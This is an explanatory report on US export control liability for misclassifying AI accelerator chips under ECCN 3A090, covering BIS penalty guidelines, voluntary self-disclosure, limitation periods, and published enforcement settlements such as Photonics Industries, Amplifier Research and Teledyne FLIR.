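A chip can pass the transistor test and still fall under 3A090.a. Suppose a data center chip has 28 billion transistors on a 200-square-millimeter die and a TPP of 1,700. The foundry can overcome the presumption because the count is below 30 billion, but the chip's performance density of 8.5 puts it in 3A090.a. The foundry therefore still needs the designer's performance figures, and should ask about any that look too low for the size of the die.

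Under Note 1, the presumption applies only to the foundry and the OSAT company, so the designer can rely on its own classification once it has the chips. When the Chilean start-up sells its slow accelerator to a customer in Brazil, it classifies the chip under the ordinary rules, finds that the chip is outside 3A090, and needs no license under that entry. If the foundry ships the same chip directly to that customer, it has to treat the chip as 3A090.a and may need a license.

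## Liability for a wrong classification

When a company ships a 3A090.a chip under another code, BIS usually charges it with a violation that followed from the error: exporting without a required license, making a false statement in the export filing, or failing to keep required records. BIS rarely brings a charge called "misclassification".

In the example of the chip with a TPP of 5,000 that an engineer recorded as 500, the exporter sends 200 chips, worth $2 million, to a Malaysian-owned data center in December 2026. It doesn't apply for a license because it thinks the chip is outside 3A090. It lists another ECCN and the designation "No License Required" in the Automated Export System, the government's database of export filings. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, there are three violations in a case like this: the unlicensed export, the false ECCN and the false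 designation.

If the correct ECCN would not have required a license either, the misclassification's only violation is the false ECCN in the filing, and BIS treats immaterial filing errors as minor. A company can face a separate record-keeping charge if it cannot produce the transaction records the EAR require, even if its ECCN was right.

### Intent, knowledge and willfulness

The government can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving intent. BIS's *Part 764*, which lists the violations, says only that no person may engage in a prohibited transaction. Its ban on false statements to the government does not mention intent either. The exporter of the 200 chips is therefore liable even if the decimal error was unintentional.

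Some charges require "knowledge". The main one is section 764.2(e), which bars a person from selling, financing, forwarding or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of known facts. A sales manager who sees a datasheet rate of 625 trillion operations at 8 bits, notices that it doesn't fit a TPP of 500 and tells the staff to ship anyway would have trouble denying knowledge.

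A crime requires willfulness, which the penalty guidelines describe as deciding to act while knowing that the action would violate US law. The decimal error is not a crime, but the manager could commit one by continuing to ship after learning the true TPP and understanding that the chip needs a license.

| Conduct | State of mind required | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export, false filing or missing records | None | $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater |
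| Dealing in an item connected with a violation | Knowledge | The same |
| Criminal violation | Willfulness | $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison |

### Maximum penalties

The maximum civil penalty has been $374,474 since January 2025, according to eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The government normally raises it every year, but did not in 2026 because the 2025 shutdown prevented publication of the October price data that the formula needs, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. The maximum depends on when the Commerce Department assesses the penalty, so a later increase could apply to a shipment made today.

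If a transaction is worth more than $187,237, the higher limit is twice its value. The limit for the Malaysian shipment is $4 million per violation, or $12 million for all three.

BIS can also deny a company's export privileges, which could cost a chipmaker far more than the fine. BIS's *Penalties* explains that other businesses may not take part with a denied person in an export transaction subject to the EAR. After certain criminal convictions, a denial order can last up to ten years. BIS can also revoke licenses, and the government can seize goods.

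The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress in February that the civil maximums "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". It compared them with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction allowed under the State Department's arms rules. A House bill would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). That would double the limit for the Malaysian shipment to $8 million per violation. A Senate bill proposed by Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim would also raise the civil penalties. Legislation was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

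### One shipment under the penalty guidelines

Most cases settle, and BIS uses the guidelines to decide what settlement to seek. BIS last amended them in September 2024, and CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* shows no later change.

BIS's Office of Export Enforcement first decides whether to seek a fine. If not, it can close the case, send a warning letter or seek a settlement without a fine, usually a suspended denial order with conditions such as training. The guidelines say that many violations involve only a good-faith misreading or simple carelessness, and that a no-action or warning letter is often enough then if there are no aggravating factors.

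If the office seeks a fine, its director decides whether the case is "egregious" (particularly serious). That decision and whether the company itself disclosed the violation determine the base penalty. In a settlement reached before BIS files charges with an administrative law judge, the office generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, so the three violations here would normally be charged as one. The table also shows a shipment of two of the same chips, worth $20,000.

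| Case | Base penalty, $2 million shipment | Base penalty, $20,000 shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Up to $1 million | Up to $10,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to $2 million | Up to $20,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to $2 million | Up to $187,237 |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to $4 million | Up to $374,474 |

A finding that the case is egregious doubles the upper limit for the large shipment but multiplies it by almost 19 for the small one. Sending two sample chips abroad can therefore be risky even if their price is low.

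The 2024 amendment made the possible penalties for mistakes on high-value transactions much higher. Previously, the guidelines capped the base penalty in a non-egregious case at $125,000 with disclosure and $250,000 without. For the Malaysian shipment, both caps are now eight times as high. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) gives the example of a disclosed $100 million transaction, for which the cap rose from $125,000 to $50 million.

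To decide whether a case is egregious, the director looks mainly at willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the aims of the controls. Willfulness and awareness favor the exporter if nobody noticed the decimal error. They favor it less if the brochure gave the correct speed and nobody compared it with the classification file, since warning signs are a consideration under the guidelines. Harm counts against the exporter regardless of what it knew, because the chips are sensitive and BIS added Malaysia to the controlled destinations over the risk of diversion. An honest mistake with advanced chips can therefore lead to a fine, while the same mistake with an ordinary component would bring a warning letter.

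The office then adjusts the base penalty up or down, but never above the statutory maximum. It considers the exporter's size, experience and record, which since 2024 can include violations more than five years old. A working compliance program, prompt correction of the cause, and evidence that BIS would probably have approved a license for the buyer can all reduce the penalty. The 2024 amendment removed the fixed percentages for some of these reductions, so a company can no longer calculate in advance how much its penalty will be reduced.

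If the exporter made only this one accidental error, disclosed it and can show that the buyer was an ordinary commercial operator, the case is probably not egregious. The base penalty is then between zero and $1 million, though aggravating factors could raise the final amount.

Classification errors tend to repeat, because a company uses the same code for every shipment of a product. With 30 such shipments, the limit for a disclosed, non-egregious case would be $30 million. Under the guidelines, the office should be "mindful" of recurring violations that come from a single inadvertent error, and misclassification is a listed example. This should help the company argue that it made one mistake, but BIS may still treat the 30 shipments as more than one violation.

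A company that refuses to settle can face all the available charges before an administrative law judge, and BIS warns that penalties are usually higher at that stage. Under BIS's *Part 766*, the company has 30 days to answer the charges and generally loses any defense it leaves out.

### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company disclosing a significant violation notifies the Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible after discovering it, then reviews its other exports and sends a full account within 180 days. Senior management must authorize the disclosure, so an engineer's own email to BIS does not qualify. The disclosure earns no credit if the government has already learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry.

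A company can report minor or technical violations in a short form and combine a quarter's worth in one submission. BIS generally resolves these within 60 days. The regulation's definition of "minor" refers to the guidelines' section on willfulness and recklessness, so the decimal error would qualify under it. But in explaining the 2024 rule, BIS wrote that a minor violation has no aggravating factors, which include harm to national security. The full procedure is therefore safer for misclassified AI chips, and BIS recommends it for anyone unsure whether a violation is minor.

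Disclosure halves the upper limit of the base penalty. It also avoids an aggravating factor, because BIS amended its guidelines in 2024 to treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as one. Disclosure does not prevent a criminal referral. However, Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains that, under a policy revised in March 2026, the Justice Department generally declines to prosecute companies that disclose, cooperate and correct the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Bosch avoided prosecution but still agreed to pay $36 million, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

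BIS fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million in 2026 over about $2.8 million of EAR99 items, even though Exyte had reported the violations itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke called the result unusual, since BIS officials had long said that nearly all disclosures end without a fine. The firm suggested that companies may prefer to resolve violations internally if BIS punishes more of those that come forward.

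The fine was about 54 percent of the value, slightly above the base limit for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Under the current guidelines, BIS would have had to find the case egregious or adjust the penalty upward to reach that figure. In two other disclosed cases the firm cites, GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of the value and Integra Technologies about 49 percent. At those three rates, the fine for the Malaysian shipment would range from roughly $58,000 to $1.07 million, so a company that discloses still faces considerable uncertainty about its fine.

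Exyte's case is weak evidence that companies do better by not disclosing violations. Without disclosure, the limit on its base penalty would have been about $2.8 million, or at least $5.6 million if BIS found the case egregious. The results of disclosure also look worse than they usually are, because settlements with fines are more visible than disclosures that end in a private letter. For a trivial filing error, a company may reasonably decide that a correction is enough. For unlicensed AI chips, disclosure still seems the better choice, because a customer, employee or freight forwarder could report the company first.

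### Reliance on a supplier, counsel or BIS

Neither the list of violations nor the penalty guidelines provides an express defense for a company that relied on someone else's classification. That reliance mainly affects the size of the penalty and whether the government can prove knowledge or willfulness.

| Source of the code | Effect on civil liability | Effect on penalty and criminal risk |
|---|---|---|
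| Supplier | No general excuse | Mitigates if the exporter made reasonable checks |
| Counsel | No excuse | Strong evidence against willfulness if counsel had all the facts |
| BIS determination | No violation from using the code if it matches the item and the current entry | Evidence of good faith even if a relevant difference later appears |

A reseller that copied the chipmaker's wrong code can argue for a lower penalty by showing that it asked for the measurements and read the control list entry. The argument is weaker if the chipmaker's data sheet contradicted the code. The chipmaker may also be liable, because section 764.2(b) prohibits causing a violation. The reseller may be able to recover some of its loss under the sales contract.

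A lawyer's opinion is useful mainly against a criminal charge, because a company that honestly followed it did not choose to break the law. To rely on the opinion in its defense, the company will probably have to show the government what it told the lawyer, including anything unfavorable. If the company gave the lawyer a total processing performance (TPP) of 500, the opinion shows good faith but does not make the classification correct.

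A BIS determination is the strongest protection, but only for the product described in the request. If BIS assigned a code based on a misplaced decimal in the request, the determination does not cover the chip the company actually makes.

### Goods already shipped

Once the exporter discovers that the 200 chips needed a license, it knows of the violation. Under section 764.2(e), it may not then repair the chips, supply parts for them or help the customer resell them unless it gets permission. An honest classification error can lead to a knowing violation if the service department carries on as usual. The same section restricts the customer's use of the chips if the customer learns of the violation.

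The exporter should stop further shipments under the wrong code, tell its service and finance departments, and find every earlier shipment with the same error. If the chips are still in transit, it should telephone the Office of Export Enforcement at once, while there may be time to stop delivery.

To continue servicing the chips, the exporter notifies the office's director of the violation and asks BIS's Office of Exporter Services for permission. The request describes the violation, the chips and their value, the parties, and the activities the exporter wants BIS to allow. Since September 2024, anyone with an interest in the goods has been able to make this request, so the Malaysian data center does not have to wait for the exporter. Bringing disclosed goods back to the United States requires only a notification, but sending them to another foreign buyer requires authorization.

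If the only violation was an error in the export filing, the company notifies BIS and corrects the filing with the Census Bureau before it resumes work on the goods. It does not need separate permission from BIS.

### How long exposure lasts

The government generally has five years to bring a civil or criminal case. The period runs from each violation, not from its discovery, so exposure for a shipment on December 1, 2026, would normally end on December 1, 2031. A company that has used the wrong code for eight years is still exposed for the last five years of shipments. If a shipment also violated sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the period for that violation is ten years.

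Filing a charging letter with the administrative law judge stops the limitations period. BIS can also ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the period during an investigation. Signing can reduce the penalty, and under the guidelines BIS will not hold a refusal against the company. But BIS may require a tolling agreement before extending the 180-day deadline for a disclosure.

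Later conduct can create new liability. If the exporter discovers the error in 2030 and then repairs the chips without permission, the repair is a separate violation with its own five-year limitations period. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A company should keep the classification file for at least five years after the product's last shipment, because the file may be its best evidence that the mistake was honest.

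## Enforcement cases on misclassification

BIS has published few cases in which a company's main mistake was a wrong ECCN. The clearest example is a 2021 settlement over lasers sent to China. In related cases, an employee falsified a correct code, a company misled the officials ruling on its product, and a company classified parts correctly but left some of their value out of a calculation. All six cases in the table ended in settlements.

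| Company | Item | Code claimed | Correct code | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonics Industries (2021) | Picosecond lasers | EAR99 | 6A005.b.6.b | BIS investigation, origin not stated | $350,000 |
| Weiss Envirotronics (2016) | Environmental test chambers | Not stated | 9B106.a | Self-disclosure | $575,000, of which $400,000 suspended |
| Thermotron Industries (2022) | Environmental test chamber | Not stated | 9B106 | Not stated | Suspended denial order, no fine |
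| Amplifier Research | Microwave amplifiers | EAR99 on some invoices | 3A001 | Self-disclosure | $500,000, all suspended |
| FLIR Systems (2021) | Thermal imaging sensor | Commerce item, not a defense article | 6A002.a.3.f, later upheld | Self-disclosure | $307,922 |
| Teledyne FLIR (2026) | Thermal cameras made in Sweden | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR because of 6A003 parts | Self-disclosure | $1 million, including other violations |

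Because the companies settled, no judge ruled on BIS's allegations. FLIR Systems, Teledyne FLIR and Thermotron admitted the allegations, while Amplifier Research and Weiss Envirotronics neither admitted nor denied them.

### Errors in self-classification

Photonics Industries makes lasers on Long Island, New York. According to BIS's *Charging Letter* (2021), it exported 25 picosecond laser systems, whose pulses last trillionths of a second, to China in three shipments in December 2014. At the end of that month it tried to export eight more. In its paperwork, the company listed the lasers as EAR99 and stated that they needed no license. They belonged in 6A005.b.6.b, an entry with national security controls, and needed a license for China. Photonics had never asked BIS for a classification.

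Comparing the laser's data sheet with 6A005 would probably have prevented the mistake, because the entry describes lasers by properties that manufacturers measure anyway, such as wavelength, pulse length and power.

BIS did not fully endorse the company's explanation, writing that Photonics had "purportedly mistakenly" self-classified the lasers. Photonics had also told its freight forwarder to name Hong Kong as the final destination in the export filings, although it knew the lasers were going to Shenzhen. The company said its customer had asked for this. BIS described the false destination in the letter but did not charge it as a separate violation.

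The false destination makes an honest mistake harder to believe but doesn't rule it out. A company that thought its lasers were EAR99 would have had little licensing reason to hide an ordinary Chinese buyer. But the customer may have had other reasons for asking Photonics to misstate the destination, and Photonics may have complied without asking what they were. The request should still have prompted the company to check both the buyer and the lasers' classification.

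The fifth charge concerned a different laser, which Photonics had correctly designated EAR99. In May 2016, when it already knew BIS was investigating the 2014 shipments, Photonics sent this laser to Sichuan University. The university had been on the Entity List since 2012, so the sale needed a license. Photonics still did not screen its foreign customers against the list.

Baker Botts' *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* reports a $350,000 penalty for all five violations. The maximum at the time was at least $311,562 per violation, or about $1.56 million in total, so Photonics paid less than a quarter of it. The maximum could have been higher depending on the price of the lasers, which the letter does not give.

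Weiss Envirotronics, of Grand Rapids, Michigan, is a less certain example. It makes environmental chambers for testing products under conditions such as extreme temperatures. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Weiss Envirotronics, Inc*, the company made 20 unlicensed exports to China, worth $3.63 million, between March 2010 and September 2013. The chambers fell under 9B106.a, which is controlled for missile technology reasons.

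The order charges the company only with exporting without a license. It does not mention a classification error, the code the company used, or its reason for not applying for a license. Misclassification is a plausible explanation, because a wrong code in a product file would cause the same violation with every sale. But Weiss could also have known the correct code and overlooked the license requirement.

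The $575,000 penalty was about 16 percent of the value of the exports. Weiss, which had reported the exports itself, had to pay only $175,000, or 5 percent of their value, provided it committed no further violation in the next two years. It also had to complete two compliance audits. The statutory limits for the 20 exports add up to about $7.6 million, so even the full penalty was less than a tenth of what BIS could have sought in a contested case.

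Another Michigan company, Thermotron Industries, settled over a single test chamber it exported to South Korea in August 2012. BIS's *Order Relating to Thermotron Industries, Inc* (2022) classifies the chamber under 9B106 as the entry read on the day of export. BIS revised the entry, including its operating temperature ranges, in April 2016. After that, the same chamber would have been outside 9B106 and would not have needed a license for South Korea.

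BIS still treated the 2012 export as a violation, because the classification on the day of shipment is what counts. But it imposed no fine, and it suspended a two-year denial of export privileges on condition that Thermotron trained its staff and broke no more rules. BIS did not explain the lenient result, though the later change to the entry suggests that the chamber was not very sensitive. A company that finds an old error should therefore keep the text of the entry from the shipment date and check whether BIS has since relaxed it.

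### A falsified classification

Amplifier Research, a manufacturer in Souderton, Pennsylvania, knew the correct classification for its microwave amplifiers. Many of them were in 3A001 and needed licenses for most destinations outside Europe. Their military uses include radar jamming and weapons guidance. Timothy Gormley, the company's export coordinator, was responsible for obtaining the licenses and also managed shipping.

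BIS's *Order Relating to Amplifier Research Corporation* describes 50 unlicensed exports, worth $2.98 million, to countries including China, India and Russia between January 2008 and June 2011. On one invoice, a coordinator crossed out "3A001" and wrote "EAR99". On another, he typed a false license number. On seven more, he blanked out details such as the classification, end use and end user.

Gormley also lied to colleagues about whether licenses existed, according to *North Wales Man Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Goods*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. He said he had been "too busy" to get them. He pleaded guilty to five counts and was sentenced to 42 months in prison and a $1,000 fine. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* also barred him from US export transactions.

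Gormley's explanation shows that people can falsify a classification without being paid to do so. He told BIS that he had routinely approved shipments once the company had applied for a license, without waiting for a decision. Some of those applications had come back without a decision because they were incomplete. He was the only employee with access to the Commerce and State Departments' online licensing systems, and the company did not audit its export procedures during those years, so nobody else could easily see that a license was missing.

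BIS brought a separate charge against Amplifier Research for acting with knowledge. It relied partly on the altered invoices and partly on the company's experience with the rules. The company had applied for licenses for 3A001 amplifiers since at least 2004, and five licenses it received while the violations were occurring covered some of the models it exported without a license.

The company had also sent BIS 82 classification requests between September 2002 and January 2007. Instead of protecting the company, the requests helped to show that it knew its amplifiers needed licenses. (The order also places 53 of the requests in the period of the 50 exports, which began a year after the last request, so at least one of its dates must be wrong.)

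BIS suspended Amplifier Research's entire $500,000 penalty for two years, but the company had to pay for an outside audit. It had disclosed the violations in November 2011, five months after removing Gormley from his position, and the settlement cites its "extraordinary cooperation" in the criminal investigation. The difference between Gormley's prison sentence and the company's suspended fine is reasonable if he deceived his employer, though the company had made the deception easy.

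### False statements made to obtain a ruling

FLIR Systems, an Oregon maker of thermal cameras, wanted to sell an uncooled focal plane array, a small heat-sensing chip, for use in smartphones. The government had generally treated such arrays as defense articles designed for military use. In April 2013 FLIR filed a commodity jurisdiction request, asking the State Department to decide that its array fell under the EAR.

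BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) describes two sets of inaccurate or incomplete statements. The first concerned a safeguard. Officials worried that somebody could remove the array from a phone and build it into a weapon sight. FLIR told them that an encrypted "handshake" would let the array work only with FLIR's own camera electronics, and that the array alone would be "effectively useless". In October 2013 BIS asked FLIR to confirm that it had designed the array this way, and a senior compliance representative did. But FLIR never successfully developed the handshake and later sold cameras without it.

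The second set concerned the market for the array, which FLIR's request described as designed "specifically for insertion into commercial smartphones". But the company had been considering other markets since at least December 2012, four months before it filed. While officials were still reviewing the request, FLIR took a camera containing the array to a defense trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian customer. After FLIR won the ruling in December 2013, it made its first sale of the cameras to that customer, for small reconnaissance drones.

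The government had classified the array under ECCN 6A002.a.3.f. FLIR disclosed its statements several years later, and in December 2018 the government upheld both the jurisdiction decision and the ECCN, though it remained concerned about those statements. The classification was still in force when FLIR settled the case. A company's inaccurate statements to officials can violate the EAR even if accurate ones would have led to the same classification.

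FLIR paid $307,922 and had to complete two internal audits. The payment equaled the fixed maximum for a single violation before January 2021, or half the former maximum for the two charges. BIS did not explain how it set the amount. The alternative limit of twice the transaction value was probably of little use because the violations were statements, not sales. The fine may have been small compared with what the ruling was worth to FLIR, but the agreement contains no sales figures.

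The ban on false statements still applies after a company files its request. If a material fact or intention changes, the company must notify BIS in writing. Suppose a chipmaker tells BIS that it neither designs nor markets a chip with a TPP of 3,000 for data centers, and BIS finds the chip outside 3A090 on that basis. If the company's sales team then starts pitching the chip to cloud providers, the company needs to correct its earlier statement and reconsider the ECCN.

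### Correct codes and a wrong calculation

Teledyne bought FLIR in May 2021. Another set of old violations led to a settlement in February 2026. This time the issue was how much controlled US content went into cameras that FLIR assembled in Sweden and sold to China. The EAR cover such a camera if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value.

FLIR shipped kits from California to Sweden, each containing a focal plane array, an electronics board and mechanical parts. According to the *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, BIS treats such a kit as a complete imaging camera under 6A003.b.4, even though the parts are unassembled. FLIR exported the kits under that entry. But when it calculated the US content of the finished camera, it counted only the array, which has its own code, 6A002.a.3.f.

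The order does not list prices, but suppose for illustration that the Swedish camera sells for $4,000, the kit is worth $1,200, and the array inside the kit is worth $800.

- FLIR's method: $800 ÷ $4,000 = 20 percent, so the camera appears to be outside the EAR
- BIS's method: $1,200 ÷ $4,000 = 30 percent, so the EAR apply

FLIR made a similar mistake with camera cores, which contain an array, electronics, a housing and sometimes a lens. FLIR left the lens out of the calculation because a lens shipped on its own would be EAR99. BIS responded that FLIR had exported a core with a lens attached, so the value of the whole product counted. In both cases the company had the right codes for the separate parts but should have used the code and value of the product it exported.

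These errors led to nine violations in 2017 and 2018, and a tenth charge was for evasion. FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer were developing the Zenmuse XT2, a drone camera made in Europe with a FLIR camera inside. They agreed on a "market collaboration fee" that raised the drone camera's price, partly to keep the US content below 25 percent. In the invented example, a fee of $800 would raise the price to $4,800 and lower the US share to 25 percent. BIS rejected this because the price no longer reflected the camera's fair market value.

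The evasion charge shows that there are limits to designing around a threshold. FLIR changed only the price used to calculate the share of US content, so BIS could argue that the real share had never fallen. A chipmaker that slows a chip until it falls below the limits of 3A090 has changed the product itself, and the chip's actual performance determines its classification code.

FLIR found the errors during a 2018 review of jurisdiction and classification and disclosed them. The $1 million penalty also covers a record-keeping violation and eight exports in 2024 to a Hong Kong address on the Entity List, which the company's screening software had failed to flag. BIS did not divide the penalty among the 19 violations, so it is unknown how much of it was for the miscalculation.

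### Cases in which the ECCN was not the problem

Several of BIS's other recent cases involve chips or chipmaking, but correct classification would not have prevented them. In some, the company was wrong about whether the EAR applied.

The American chip equipment maker Applied Materials sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly. The subsidiary shipped them to SMIC, a Chinese foundry that had been on the Entity List since 2020. There were 56 such shipments, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

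The company had apparently treated the Korean assembly as a "substantial transformation", the customs test for whether work in another country gives a product a new origin. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* (2026), the settlement rejects this test for deciding whether a US-origin item is subject to the EAR. Arnold & Porter (2026) conclude that BIS considers the doctrine limited to customs law. The penalty was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the shipments.

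Bosch also misjudged the reach of the EAR. According to the announcement on BIS's *News and Updates* page, the German company sent Huawei and its affiliates about $72.4 million of sensors and automotive software between 2020 and 2024. Bosch made the items outside the United States, but they were subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with US technology. Bosch disclosed the shipments, and its penalty of about $36 million was half their value.

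In the cases against Exyte and Coastal, a California manufacturer, the products were EAR99 and the violations arose from who the buyer was. According to Troutman, Exyte was fined $1.5 million over items that distributors of one of its Chinese subsidiaries had passed to SMIC's Beijing company. The goods were already in China, so the violation was a transfer within the country. JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte* adds that BIS made payment a condition of Exyte's export licenses.

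Coastal sold brushes made of polyvinyl alcohol, a soft synthetic material. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that the brushes went to two SMIC companies, usually through distributors but sometimes directly. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal export compliance policies or did not know that these sales needed a license. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations between May 2021 and May 2024, involving about $400,000 of goods, and a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods.

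Edwards (2026), a trade lawyer, concludes from the Exyte, Applied Materials and Teledyne FLIR settlements that BIS is pursuing "flawed legal interpretations" as well as obvious diversion. This matters for misclassification because many wrong codes result from a sincere but mistaken reading of an entry. However, BIS would not necessarily treat such a mistake as severely as it treated Applied Materials, because that company's machines went to a listed Chinese foundry, which is itself a serious aggravating fact.

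### No published case on 3A090 or 4A090

As of early December 2026, no published BIS order or criminal case appears to be based on a company wrongly classifying a chip under an entry other than 3A090, or a server under one other than 4A090. The government's AI chip cases mainly concern where the chips went.

The largest case is the March 2026 indictment of three people over servers made by Super Micro. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. In the report, BIS describes the case as diversion and does not mention a dispute over the servers' ECCN. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

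In a joint statement on the Singaporean company Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that 17 people had been charged with semiconductor smuggling in six investigations under the current administration. The departments are also investigating Megaspeed but have not charged it. Commerce opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected the company in Singapore the following month. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. These steps help establish who has the chips, but they would reveal a wrong ECCN only by chance.

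A smuggler can sometimes export a server under its correct code by naming a false buyer. A wrong code matters when the seller is open about the customer but thinks the product needs no license. The closest case is the possible penalty against TSMC over the dies in Huawei's processors, since TSMC may not have known what the finished chips could do. The government has not published any charges.

The lack of a case is weak evidence that companies have applied the entries correctly. The six settlements in the table each came about five to ten years after the first violation. BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, so a case about an early mistake could still be in progress.

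Any mistakes are probably more common among small server makers than among the large chip designers. A small server maker may forget to change a classification code when a customer adds an L4 card, and such an error could go unnoticed outside the company for years.

### Misclassification in the 2025 totals

BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and imposed $108.1 million in civil penalties. Only 11 of the actions were settlements with companies or individuals over violations of the EAR, not counting a separate case under the antiboycott rules. Another 29 were orders denying export privileges to people already convicted of crimes, many of them for smuggling guns. The remaining 13 imposed, renewed or amended temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines.

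BIS summarizes each settlement in its report. None of the summaries describes a wrong ECCN as the violation.

| Main subject of the settlement | Settlements | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to parties on the Entity List | 4 | $101.6 million |
| Sales or transfers to Russia | 4 | $5.4 million |
| Sales to Iran | 2 | $1.1 million |
| False export values and missing records | 1 | None |

These penalties add up to the full $108.1 million. Cadence, which makes chip design software, accounts for 88 percent of it. Ten of the summaries give a classification, and in all ten the items were EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The companies needed licenses because of the customer or the country, so reading the technical parameters more carefully would not have helped them.

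The summaries are only a few sentences long, and a full order may contain a classification error that its summary omits. One company, Haas Automation, also filed inaccurate export information for some shipments to Russia, but the summary does not specify which details were wrong. Still, if misclassification contributed to any of these 11 cases, BIS did not consider it important enough to mention in its summary.

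### Why published cases are a biased sample

BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year, about 41 for each settlement. It does not publish the letters or a breakdown of their subjects. Good-faith mistakes often end in a warning letter or no action, so honest misclassification could be common in BIS's files yet almost absent from its published cases.

BIS also chooses which cases to pursue. In a speech on its enforcement priorities, a senior BIS official said "we don't have the resources to monitor every export", so the agency concentrates on the cases that matter most for national security. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, found that almost every case in a group it reviewed in 2026 involved goods sent to SMIC. A sale to a known Chinese foundry is more likely to attract investigators than the sale of a misclassified amplifier to an ordinary factory.

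Misclassification is also harder to detect. Customs officers and BIS agents can compare a buyer's name with the Entity List in seconds, but a false EAR99 designation looks the same as a correct one until somebody examines the product. In fiscal 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, mainly to find out who had the goods and what they were doing with them. The company is often the only party with both the technical data and a reason to check the classification.

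At least four of the six cases in the table came to light because the company reported itself. The table therefore overrepresents companies that review their classifications, and the worst-run companies may be missing because they never discovered their mistakes. These cases are not evidence that compliance reviews lead to more violations or that companies without a published case have better records.

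Some misclassifications also cannot be identified from the published documents, because a settlement need not include the reason the company had no license. A count of orders that contain the word "misclassified" would omit the Weiss case, even if a wrong code led to all 20 unlicensed exports.

Companies that choose too strict a code do not appear in enforcement cases, because choosing one breaks no rule. The cases therefore cannot show how often companies choose the wrong code, or whether the wrong codes are more often too strict or too lenient.

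Errors may also become more common. CSIS observes that the government has slowed its training and outreach on export controls while penalties have risen. However, BIS reports that its exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase could mean that exporters are getting more help, or that they are finding the rules harder to follow.
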